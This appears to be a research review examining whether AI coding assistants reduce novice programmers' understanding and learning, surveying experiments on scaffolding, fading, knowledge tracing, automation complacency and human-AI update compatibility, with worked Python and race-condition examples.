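*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) used a test closer to a problem working programmers might face, in which they build something with an assistant and it breaks when the assistant isn't available.

The 78 participants were novices. Most were undergraduates in computing and related subjects, and 25 had recently finished intensive coding courses. They could write a loop in JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build an application that let students log in, choose courses and get a warning when two courses clashed. Sankaranarayanan assigned 26 people to each of three groups. The first worked without AI. The second used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could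 insert its code with one click. The third used the same editor and model, but had to explain in their own words why a block of code worked before they could insert it. A different model, GPT-4o, evaluated each explanation and provided guiding questions if it was too shallow.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI for everyone and broke their programs by removing the "await" keywords from the enrolment function, along with the code that undid a change when saving it failed. This created a race condition in which the page showed that a course had been added before the server had stored it, and the course vanished when the student reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the fault.

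| Condition | Score of the finished application | Time spent building | Repaired the fault without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65.2% | 88 min | 18 of 26 |
| AI, no restrictions | 92.4% | 48 min | 6 of 26 |
| AI, explanation required | 89.1% | 65 min | 16 of 26 |

The two AI groups' scores on the finished applications did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.64), but one group repaired the fault nearly three times as often as the other. This is the clearest case in the literature of *Y* failing to reveal *K*.

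Sankaranarayanan's experiment is also better evidence about cause than Shen and Tamkin's six patterns, because Sankaranarayanan randomly chose who had to explain the code. That requirement made the difference, but the reason may have been the explaining or just the extra sixteen minutes with the program, which Sankaranarayanan concedes might have contributed.

The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. The fault was a piece of missing code that people had supposedly written themselves. Sankaranarayanan confirms that everyone in the two AI groups had a working enrolment system before the code went missing, but doesn't confirm this for the people working by hand, who had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out. Some of them may have been repairing a smaller program, which is easier to search. They had also spent nearly twice as long with their code as the people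 who used AI freely.

Sankaranarayanan then subtracts the repair rate from the application score and calls the result "epistemic debt", which comes to 69.3 points for unrestricted AI. That number is best ignored, because the application score is an average test score and the repair rate is the share of people who fixed one fault, so the difference between them has no meaning.

Six people with unrestricted AI did repair the fault. While building, they had asked the assistant for an explanation 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for the twenty who failed. They asked why it had used a certain feature, while the others gave instructions such as "make the button blue" and rarely scrolled through the output. As with Shen and Tamkin's patterns, the six may have asked better questions because they were already better programmers.

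### Explaining code that one has just produced

Few juniors ever lose their assistant during a crisis. They are more often tested when a reviewer asks why their code works the way it does. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well programmers can answer that question.

The study's 69 participants were 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Each did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tool they liked and one with none. The order varied so that practice or tiredness wouldn't favour either condition. The tasks suited each group's level, such as adding features to a small game or writing tests for a program that manages films. After each task, an OpenAI model read the participant's code and wrote technical questions about it, which the participant answered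 in writing.

People completed far more with AI. *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, a summary of the results in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports median completeness of 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without. But the median share of correct answers fell from 100% without AI to 87.5% with it. After adjusting for experience and type of task, using AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.58. If 90% of people would answer a question correctly after working without AI, about 84% would do so after working with it.

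This loss is smaller than in the other two experiments. It was significant on open questions, such as why the programmer had implemented something a certain way, but not on closed questions about where the code did something. The loss was largest where the AI had helped most. When programmers wrote a set of tests from scratch, median completeness rose from 42.5 to 100 with AI, while the median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 67%. Professionals and researchers showed a loss too, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

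The loss is hard to interpret because each person answered questions about their own code, and people with AI usually had more of it. Somebody who had written a third of a program by hand was asked only about that third, all of which they had thought through minutes earlier. Part of the difference may therefore come from the amount of code rather than how it was written. The distinction may not matter in a job, where programmers are responsible for everything they submit.

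People are not always good judges of what makes code hard to follow. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development (2026)* quotes a participant who found human-written code easier to understand, but the example they gave, some unfamiliar code from the experiment, was also AI-generated. Among the other participants, six had started spending longer studying the generated code, and seven asking for smaller pieces at a time. Many accepted understanding less when the task was unimportant or easy to check, which is sensible for someone who already has the skill but riskier for someone still learning it.

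In a new job, programmers mostly change code that other people wrote. For *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues gave ten undergraduates an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. The students added one feature without Copilot, then a very similar one with it. With Copilot they worked 35% faster and made 50% more progress, spending less time writing code by hand and searching the web. But they all used Copilot second, when they already knew the application better, so some of the gain probably came from familiarity. Shihab and colleagues didn't test understanding, but in interviews the students worried that they didn't know how or why the suggestions worked.

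The same laboratory then tested this in *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the experiment with 15 graduate students and added a comprehension test after each feature, with questions such as what would happen if someone removed a certain block of code. Copilot again made the students faster and their code more correct, but their understanding did not improve (*p* = 0.59). The students again worked with Copilot second, so their scores would be expected to rise a little from familiarity alone. The lack of improvement could therefore hide a small loss, or Copilot may have had no effect, and 15 people are too few to tell which. The students who understood most went back 4.7 times as often as those who understood least to look at code they had just written.

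### Does the loss last?

A programmer who can't answer a question today may never have needed the answer, and so may not have forgotten anything important. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) analysed results from 55 first-year computing students who solved three problems in C, some with ChatGPT and some with an ordinary web search. They followed up with their participants after two days, which is still a short gap but longer than in most studies.

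The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code and the search group 69%. On ten questions about what they had just done, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%, and two days later they scored 39% and 52%. Neither group forgot much in between, so the gap had opened while they were working. Forty-one percent of the ChatGPT group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one person in the search group.

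These questions mixed general concepts with details of the particular solutions, and a person can be a good programmer without remembering the exact code they wrote the day before. The ChatGPT group had also spent only 16 minutes on the problems, compared with 24 for the others. Bergh and Vassar deliberately did not adjust for this difference, reasoning that saving time is one of the tool's effects and may be how it reduces learning. For a firm, this raises the question of what juniors do with the time they save. If they spend it on another task that the assistant also does, that time won't help them learn.

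Fan cites a longer study outside programming, in which Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

### Results that point the other way

Some experiments have found no loss, or even a gain, in what people can do without AI. Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught beginners Python in 2023, some of them with Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote code on request. Austin Henley reports that in a test without AI a week later, the Codex group scored 59% on coding tasks and the others 50%. Bergh and Vassar note that the difference was not statistically significant. Among the half of learners who scored best on a test before the course, those who had used Codex did significantly better, scoring 74% compared with 60%.

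*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* describes a project at the Technical University of Munich in which Bassner and colleagues compared students who had no AI, an AI tutor that gave advice but no solutions, or a general chatbot. Both AI groups did better on the exercise and felt less frustrated, but neither learned more or less than the students without AI. Mayr (2026), in *Knowledge Markers*, also cites a course where Kosar and colleagues found no clear difference in performance between students who used ChatGPT and those who didn't.

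*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) combined ten studies of learning to program, with 1,069 participants. On average, AI raised exam results by 0.14 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47, so the true average could be zero. In three of the studies, students could use AI in the exam itself, and this explained more of the variation between studies than any other factor Maier and colleagues examined. The average therefore mixes performance with AI and the ability to program alone.

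Maier and colleagues also found that programmers worked faster with AI in laboratory experiments, by 0.73 standard deviations. The effect was much smaller in companies (0.19) and almost zero in open-source projects (0.01), and neither of the last two effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. These studies appeared between 2022 and 2025, before agents could do most of what they can do now, so today's gains are likely to be larger.

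The studies may disagree about learning partly because they asked participants to do different things. Kazemitabaar's participants were taking a course, with exercises designed to teach them. Shen and Tamkin's had to finish a job as fast as possible, for a fee that didn't depend on learning. That is much closer to paid work, where a junior with a deadline has good reason to let the assistant write the code. But this explanation hasn't been tested directly, and the small samples alone would produce some disagreement.

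A result that Fan cites suggests that a single average may be misleading, because the effect of an assistant varied with how people used it. Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people an assistant and then tested everyone without it. Those who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain was still there a week later. The gain came mostly from people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once it was gone. InfoQ describes a similar pattern in a study by Jošt and colleagues of 32 students who learned React over ten weeks. The more the students used AI to write and debug code, the lower their final grades, while using it for explanations made no significant difference. In both studies people chose how to use the tool, so the same caution applies as with Shen and Tamkin's patterns.

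### Would an assistant that learned have made a difference?

Engineers who make the original argument blame the fixed assistant, and nearly all the evidence comes from fixed assistants. Participants in Shen and Tamkin's study and in Sankaranarayanan's each used one model for a single session. Bergh and Vassar turned off ChatGPT's memory so that every student had the same tool. None of these studies compared a fixed assistant with one that learned from its user, so the question has no experimental answer. Their results still make some answers much more likely than others.

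The most obvious benefit of an assistant that had learned from all its earlier users' corrections would be better code. Shen and Tamkin's assistant could already write a correct solution to both tasks. The four people who had it write everything met few or no errors, finished fastest, and scored 39%. A more accurate assistant would have given them nothing more to learn from. It might even have removed a chance to learn, since people seem to learn from errors they solve alone. The four who kept asking the AI to fix their errors didn't benefit from them and scored lowest of all.

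An assistant that remembered the project and the user's preferences would also need less explanation, so the user could get the right result from a shorter request. If Shen and Tamkin are right that the effort of composing a question helps people learn, each such improvement would remove a little more of that effort. A junior using this assistant might end up understanding less than one who had to explain everything again each morning. This is a guess, and it leaves out an assistant that keeps track of what the junior knows and adjusts its help, which would be a different kind of learning from following corrections.

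Sankaranarayanan's experiment gives the strongest reason to think that the assistant's ability to learn is not what matters. Both AI groups used the same version of the same model, so its inability to improve can't explain why one group repaired the fault 6 times out of 26 and the other 16 times. Better models may make such repairs rarer, but they would not change what the novices had learned during the experiment.

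The same experiment bears on the complaint that explaining something to a machine is wasted effort. The people who did well had to explain code to a model, often two or three times, before they could insert it. If the explaining is what helped them, as Sankaranarayanan believes, it helped even though the model retained none of what they wrote.

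## Help that is fitted to the learner and then withdrawn

Good teachers help beginners a lot at first and then gradually stop. Education researchers call the temporary help scaffolding and its gradual withdrawal fading. Both have to fit the learner, who can avoid the difficult part if help continues too long and may get stuck if it ends too early.

### One exercise at three levels

Suppose a beginner is learning loops in Python. A loop repeats an instruction for every item in a list, and the first exercise is to add up the even numbers in one. In week one the teacher supplies nearly all of the program:

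```
total = 0
for number in numbers:
    if ____________:
        total = total + number
```

The student fills in the condition, then works through the list 3, 4, 6 on paper, writing down the total after each number. The teacher explains why the first line comes before the loop. If it were inside, it would reset the total to zero for every number, and the program would give 6 instead of 10.

In week three the student counts the words in a text that have more than five letters. The teacher gives no code this time and answers a request for help with a question, such as what the count should be before the loop starts. In week five the student has to find the longest word. The teacher now helps only after the student has run the program, seen it fail and suggested a reason. If the student has put the starting line inside the loop, they have to find that mistake themselves.

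To do this, the teacher has to know what the student managed alone last time. A student who still can't explain why the total is initialized above the loop isn't ready for week three, and one who learned loops in another language should skip week one.

A general-purpose assistant will normally write all three programs in full for anyone who asks, in week five just as in week one. Without a record of what the student can do, nothing in the software makes it help less. Agent memory in current products would not necessarily change that, because it mostly records what users want, and a student with a deadline usually wants the finished program.

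An assistant that never learns about its user could therefore harm a junior directly, but only if nobody else withdraws the help. The junior could stop asking for it, a teacher could limit what the tool gives, or a rule could ban the tool on a fixed date, as in an exam.

### Limits set in advance

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested the second possibility with school mathematics in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which PNAS published in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms of a Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, the experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15% of the term's curriculum.

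One group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second also had a GPT-4 chat program much like ChatGPT. The third had a version with safeguards. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it included teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice results, compared with no AI | Exam results, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
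| Plain GPT-4 | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT-4 with safeguards | 127% better | No detectable difference |

The percentages are relative, so 17% worse means the average grade was about a sixth lower, not 17 points lower. Bastani and colleagues think students with the plain version used it as a "crutch" during practice.

Neither version learned from its user. Fan points out that the safeguards were instructions and limits placed around the model, so any company offering an assistant could add similar ones. This is good evidence that a fixed assistant can avoid the damage that plain GPT-4 did, but weaker evidence that the safeguards removed the damage completely, since a small loss could have gone undetected.

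The safeguards did not make the students better at mathematics either. According to The Hechinger Report, students who practised on their own did as well on the exam as those who had solved 127% more practice problems with hints. The safeguarded version limited its help from the start but did not reduce it as a student improved, and students may have relied on the hints much as others relied on the answers. The school also decided which version each student could open, while most junior engineers can get a complete answer whenever they want one.

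Fan cites one trial with a much better result, in which Kumar and colleagues had 968 adults practise empathic communication. The participants did the communicating, and the AI only evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Empathic communication is very different from programming, but this division of work resembles a traditional code review.

### Leaving it to the learner

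Early evidence from programming was encouraging. In a 2023 study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, beginners taught with Codex did no worse once it was removed than those taught without it. It seemed possible that beginners would take only as much help as they needed.

Later work found that this depends heavily on the beginner. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of research on teaching people to work with AI agents, reports that some novices use generated code to understand a problem, while others come to depend on it and do worse when they have to work alone. Prather and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI sped up novices who were already capable and made things harder for those who were struggling. According to Alenezi, the strugglers often finished with an "illusion of competence", believing they had done better than they had.

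This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on learners to withdraw their own help. Learners have to notice that they can't yet write a loop before they can decide to practise, and the novices who most need the practice are apparently the worst at noticing.

Alenezi also cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, about two thirds of which reported that relying too much on AI had led to superficial learning. This count shows little about how large the loss was or how many students in each course were affected. Small studies are also common in this field. Fan cites a separate review of 56 studies of AI and learning, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet a minimum standard for detecting an effect.

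Liu and colleagues, also cited by Fan, studied a much larger sample of 1,222 people. Those with AI help did better while they had it, but about 0.42 standard deviations worse afterwards. The loss was mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. But people chose what to ask for, just as they chose how to use AI in Shen and Tamkin's study.

A workplace experiment found a similar split over a longer period. Autor and colleagues gave some practising patent lawyers an AI tool for three months, then gave all the lawyers a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than those who hadn't, but juniors on average did not. Juniors who had used it were more likely than the comparison group to score well, and also more likely to score poorly. Autor and colleagues think the tool helped some juniors learn faster and did the work for others.

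### A rule that takes the tool away

Chess players have trained with computers for decades and still have to play tournaments without them. Gaessler and Piezunka found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among lower-rated players. The computer served as the opponent, so players still had to choose all their own moves.

Competitive programming has a similar arrangement, except that the computer can now do all the work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied Codeforces, a website where anyone can practise on short programming problems and enter contests. Codeforces rates users by their results against one another, and nothing there prevents them from using AI. The International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school students, have qualifying rounds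 followed by supervised finals where contestants can't use AI.

Yao followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 and matched 2,480 of them to the two contests' published lists of finalists. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from three habits in people's practice:

- They solved more problems at the first attempt.
- They needed fewer attempts for each problem they solved.
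- They made fewer quick retries, meaning another attempt within thirty minutes of a failed one.

Someone who writes their own code usually submits it, finds a bug and submits it again, while generated code often passes on the first try. When it fails, the user may not understand it well enough to fix it quickly. Yao combined the three habits into a single score.

The ratings analysis covers the 6,690 users who were still practising after ChatGPT's release and compares people who had similar ratings before it. Among the 5,283 who were not finalists, people whose practice looked one standard deviation more AI-like gained about 18 fewer rating points, a small difference given that the average user gained 300. The gap was about 34 points for non-finalists who entered their first rated contest after GitHub Copilot launched in June 2021. For those who had started by 2018, it was about 6 points,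 which could easily be chance.

Yao found no detectable link among the 1,407 finalists and attributes this to screening. Someone who has AI solve the practice problems learns little from them and probably fails a qualifying round without AI. People who qualify despite AI-like practice are more likely to have used AI for explanations or checking and still done the work.

The finals offer some support for this. Yao studied 67 university contestants who started competing after Copilot's launch. Those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern tended to be in higher-scoring teams, compared with the same relationship among contestants from before AI. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, against an average of 4.8. Three contestants share each team's score, so the effect of one person's practice is hard to isolate.

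The weakest part of Yao's argument is the measure of AI use. Users who were already established did not change their habits when ChatGPT came out. The difference between older and newer users was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI should have been less help than on easy ones. Instead of using AI, people may have been getting better at checking their code before submitting it, or retrying less often because they had lost interest. The result for finalists is also fragile, because when Yao included people who had practised less, AI-like practice was associated with slower growth among finalists as well.

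Even if the screening explanation is right, a ban could have two different effects. It may only separate people who would have done the work anyway from those who wouldn't. Or contestants may practise differently because they know they will have to perform without AI. In that case, the upcoming contest leads people to withdraw their own help, and the assistant doesn't need to remember anything about them. Yao's data fit both possibilities. Finalists also had coaches and teammates, who may have withdrawn some of the help.

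Yao cites an MIT committee that recommends a version of this for university courses, in which students may use AI freely on assignments but not on the main assessment. A junior engineer who already has a job may never face such a test, unless the assistant fails when something needs fixing.

### When the help is too little

Two trials suggest that allowing only hints and questions, the easiest rule for preventing too much help, can leave beginners with nothing they can act on.

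*Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a semester-long trial with 329 students in a university course on design and programming. For this part of the course, the students wrote study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions about web design, rather than code. An AI commented on each draft, and the researchers randomly assigned each student to receive one of three kinds of comment all semester. The first kind gave instructions, such as to replace a wrong answer with a more believable one. The second only asked questions, such as whether all the wrong answers belonged to the same category. The third mixed the two.

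Students revised 21.1% of drafts after instructions, 12.1% after questions alone and 27.5% after a mixture of the two. The mixed comments were the longest, at about 134 words compared with 83 for instructions and 97 for questions, so length may partly explain their higher revision rate. Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that some students considered the questions and sensibly decided not to revise. Students' confidence and the quality of their finished work did not differ significantly between the groups, and the median quality score was 4.3 out of 5 in all three. Alsaiari and colleagues think the drafts may already have been good before the AI commented, leaving little room for improvement, but the scores cover only the finished work, so they don't show whether this is true.

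Fan counts the trial by Alsaiari and colleagues as evidence that an assistant's design changes what people can do without it, though a table in Fan's paper marks the trial's learning outcome as only partly measured. The trial did not test anyone without the AI. It shows how often students acted on help, which is necessary for learning from that help but is not the same as learning.

The second trial is closer to the debate about juniors because the students wrote programs. *AI Cosmos* (2026), a paper by a Tsinghua University team about a learning platform of the same name, compares three assistants built on the same model. An ordinary chatbot would write complete solutions. A "teacher" version was instructed not to supply them. The AI Cosmos version had the same restriction, but students could also run and debug their code in a workspace shared with the AI.

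All three groups had help withdrawn over a fixed sequence of three problems. Each student solved the first with the assistant, the second with help only when needed, and the third alone. A week later, everyone took a contest-style test with two new problems.

| Assistant | Students | Average test score (out of 100) | New problems mastered (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cosmos, with a shared workspace | 19 | 68.0 | 1.11 |
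| Ordinary chatbot | 17 | 61.5 | 0.76 |
| "Teacher" that withheld full solutions | 18 | 49.8 | 0.50 |

The "teacher" did worst, but the trial was too small to be confident about the order. Only 54 of the 140 students recruited completed it, and they were split between an easier and a harder track, which left 7 to 11 students for each assistant in each track. The differences between the three average scores could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.20). But the number of problems mastered, meaning solved with an essentially complete and correct algorithm, differed significantly between AI Cosmos and the "teacher" (*p* = 0.024).

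If the result holds up, the useful addition was a place to try out code. A beginner who gets only a hint still has to turn it into working code, and running it shows them whether they understood the hint. Working programmers can already run their code whenever they like.

AI Cosmos also saves records of students' practice for use in later sessions. The team did not test that feature separately, so the trial can't show whether it helps. The trial also can't show whether the fading helped, because every group followed the same sequence of three problems.

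### Software that keeps a record of the learner

Intelligent tutoring systems, which are much older than chatbots, are designed to do what the teacher does in the loop exercise. They estimate what a student knows and choose the next problem accordingly. According to The Hechinger Report, well-designed systems helped students learn significantly more, but many students didn't want to use them.

A common way of making the estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing. It treats a skill as either learned or not learned, and updates the probability that the student has learned it after each answer. Let *p* be that probability before the answer, *s* the chance that someone who has the skill slips and gets it wrong, and *g* the chance that someone without the skill gets it right anyway. After a correct answer, the new probability is

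*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

If *p* is 0.4, *s* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.2, a correct answer raises the estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75. After one or two more correct answers, the software could reasonably start to help less.

Now suppose the student has an assistant that will write the program. Someone who doesn't understand loops may then get the exercise right nine times out of ten, so *g* is 0.9. The estimate after a correct answer is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54), or 0.4, the same as before the answer, so the correct answer provides no information about the student. This example is simplified, but it shows why a record of finished work is not enough to judge skill. Software that took the practice results in the Turkish experiment as a measure of skill would have withdrawn help first from the students with the hints, who had learned no more than those without.

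In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested a way around this in a Python course. They considered how students reached an answer as well as the answer itself. A language model judged how many serious attempts each student had made, ignoring changes such as corrected spacing. It also rated the student's conversations with the chatbot. Asking what a variable stood for suggested that the student was trying to understand the program, while repeatedly asking for the answer suggested the opposite.

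From this evidence, the software estimated each student's starting level, the highest level they were likely to reach and how fast they were learning. It tracked many possible combinations of the three and updated their probabilities as new evidence came in. To choose the next problem from four levels of difficulty, it simulated many sequences of problems, picked the sequence that seemed to lead to the best final performance, and gave the student its first problem. The software repeated the calculation after the student solved that problem.

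The five-month course ran in ten Taipei high schools in 2025. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned students to either this personalised sequence or a fixed one that went from easy to hard. Everyone had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. The main analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students, excluding those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or weren't comparable for other reasons.

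In a supervised written exam without AI, the students with the personalised sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. If scores followed a bell curve, the average student in that group would have done better than about 56% of the other group. Chung and colleagues equate this to as much as six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, but Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". It is a poor guide to the effect of an optional five-month course.

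Students in the personalised group also practised for longer, spending about an hour on each of the ten modules, compared with half an hour or less in the other group. Chung and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to this greater engagement. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* correctly reports that the improvement came without extra teaching time, but the students put in extra time of their own. It isn't clear how much the other group would have gained from the fixed sequence if its students had also practised for an hour per module.

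Students new to Python gained more than those with experience, who did just as well with the fixed sequence. This fits the idea of scaffolding and suggests that software that keeps a record of the learner may matter most in the first months. Everyone in the trial had volunteered for a course that could help with university applications, so they were probably more motivated than most beginners.

This is the closest there is to a direct comparison of a tutor that adapts to the learner with the same tutor held constant. But the software adapted the difficulty of the problems, while the chatbot followed the same instructions about giving help throughout. No trial in programming appears to have compared a tutor that helps less as the learner improves with the same tutor giving constant help. Several companies already offer learning modes that give hints before answers, but Fan searched for published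 tests of whether any of them improves learning and found none up to mid-2026.

The Taipei trial also separates improvement in the assistant's programming from improvement in how its help is fitted to the learner, which the argument about juniors tends to treat as one. The chatbot did not become a better programmer from what the students wrote, so it would count as a fixed assistant in this debate. A separate program kept a record of each student and used it to choose the next problem. Conversely, a coding agent could remember every correction a junior made and still write the whole program each time.

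A record like this is harder to keep at work. The Taipei software had access to every edit and chose from about forty prepared problems in each module, but a junior's next task is usually whatever the customer needs. An assistant could still adjust how much of that task it does. A senior who assigns the work can also give the junior a bug slightly too hard for them and ask them to try it before opening the assistant.

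## Learning to catch the mistakes of a tool that does not change

A fixed assistant might be better for a learner in one respect than one that keeps improving. If its faults stay the same, a user can learn where they are and watch for them. A user who knows the tool is imperfect also has a reason to stay alert, and each fault they catch may teach them something about programming. The argument needs all three claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

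### Learning where a tool fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used an online game to study how people learn to catch an AI's mistakes. Players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. They could accept the advice or press a button that always gave the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and the button earned nothing. To do well, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

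For one player, Marvin's advice was wrong on every small circle. The player lost money on a small red circle and began overriding the advice on those, then lost more on small blue ones and learned to override those too. After one more mistake on a red one, the player distrusted the advice on all small circles and made the best choice each time.

Players found it harder to learn when Marvin would fail if his failures took more features to describe, or if he failed on a type of object only some of the time. The results probably overstate how well people learn, because Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of the players.

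Bansal and colleagues chose the game's rule for defective objects at random, so players got better at using Marvin without getting better at judging objects. A junior could likewise learn that an assistant is bad at date calculations, and always ask a colleague to check them, without learning to do them.

A coding assistant's mistakes are harder to learn than Marvin's were. Even when the model's weights are fixed, the assistant usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the same request may produce correct code today and faulty code tomorrow. Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026) note in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* that output also varies with the prompt, the context and the model version. Marvin's players struggled to learn the kind of fault that turns up in one attempt out of five.

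### When an update moves the errors

Bansal and colleagues, in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), used the same game to test what happens when the AI improves. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 objects and 85% for the next 75. For some players, the update only removed errors, so a Marvin that had failed on blue squares now failed only on small ones. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right.

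Compared with what they would have earned without an update, players earned more if the update only removed some of Marvin's errors and less if it introduced new ones. The second group earned less even though the update made Marvin more accurate, because of what they had learned about Marvin. Someone who knew nothing about Marvin and accepted everything would have averaged zero cents per object before the update (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0) and one cent after it (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1).

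Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves users' knowledge with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They simulated updates by training one model on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000. In one test, predicting which patients would die in hospital, the successor was clearly better overall but scored only 0.40. To raise the score, they added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

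*L*ₙₑw = *L* + λ*D*

*L* is the usual measure of error, *D* is the new model's error on the examples the old model got right, and λ sets the weight given to *D*. A small penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a large one reduced accuracy more.

When makers replace the models behind coding assistants every few months, a junior who learned an assistant's weak spots in spring may be checking the wrong things by autumn. The argument depends on a stable tool, which hardly exists unless a firm keeps an old model and gives up the better code it could get from a new one.

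Bansal and colleagues' result also gives fixed assistants only limited support, because it counts mainly against changes that don't come from the user's own corrections, such as a new release or training on other people's reactions. If an assistant stopped making the errors its user had corrected and changed in no other way, that would be a compatible update, the kind that helped Marvin's players.

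### Staying alert

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a simple model of effort. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, and checking a case carefully always gives the right answer but takes effort worth 0.1. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking is worthwhile, and every decision is correct. If it is right 95% of the time, a sensible person stops checking and is wrong in one case out of twenty. The better AI leads to worse decisions, though the person is better off because they save the effort of checking.

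Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each for a software engineering post that required mathematical ability. The applications came from real people's records in an international survey, so Dell'Acqua knew each applicant's score on a mathematics test. Recruiters were randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three AIs, and those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The main analysis leaves out each recruiter's first 12 applications, which were practice, and 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The estimates below adjust for differences between the recruiters.

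| AI's accuracy | Advice followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 sec | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 sec | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 sec | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 sec | 85% |

There is clear evidence that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 50% longer on each application, but much less that they made better decisions. They did one percentage point better than recruiters with the 85% AI, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The difference came close to significance only on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence (*p* = 0.06).

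The title's metaphor doesn't fit the figures well either. Recruiters with an AI that was 85% accurate would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted all its advice. They overrode about a quarter of it and were right 74% of the time, so paying closer attention would have helped only if it had also improved their judgement.

The results for inexperienced recruiters are the most relevant to junior programmers. With the weaker AI, they spent about nine seconds longer on each application than inexperienced recruiters without AI, but their decisions were only 0.4 percentage points better. Experienced recruiters spent about eleven seconds longer and improved by 3.1 points. The study had only 49 inexperienced recruiters across its four conditions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that paying closer attention helps mainly people who already know what to look for.

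None of the AIs changed during the experiment. The recruiters' effort depended on how good the AI was, so a fixed assistant that rarely fails would probably make its user just as inattentive as an improving one. Dell'Acqua suggests tools designed to keep people engaged, or stronger incentives, rather than simply buying worse AI.

Programmers may already be somewhat wary of AI-written code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers who knew Copilot had written some code searched it harder and looked back and forth more often between the code and its comments.

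### A seat sold twice

Suppose a junior asks an assistant for a function that books a theatre seat, and gets this:

```
async def book_seat(show_id, user_id):
    show = await db.get_show(show_id)
    if show.seats_left > 0:
        await db.set_seats_left(show_id, show.seats_left - 1)
        await db.add_booking(show_id, user_id)
        return True
    return False
```

The function looks up the show, checks that a seat is left, reduces the number of seats by one and records the booking, waiting for the database at each "await". It works correctly if the junior tests it by booking seats one at a time until none are left.

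Now one seat is left, and Ana and Ben both press the button at almost the same moment:

1. Ana's request reads the number of seats left, which is 1.
2. Before it has saved a new number, the server turns to Ben's request, which also reads 1.
3. Ana's request saves 0 and records a booking.
4. Ben's request is still using the 1 it read earlier, so it saves 0 too and records another booking.

No single line looks wrong, so to see the fault the junior has to know that the server can switch to another customer's request at any `await`, and that `show.seats_left` is a copy that may be out of date when the function uses it. They also have to know how to fix it. A database can check and reduce the number of seats in one step and report whether the reduction succeeded, and the function should record a booking only if it did.

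Someone who knows half of this might ask the assistant for a lock, which makes requests take turns. An ordinary lock works while the company runs one copy of its server. When the company adds a second copy to handle more customers, the copies don't share the lock, and the theatre starts selling some seats twice again.

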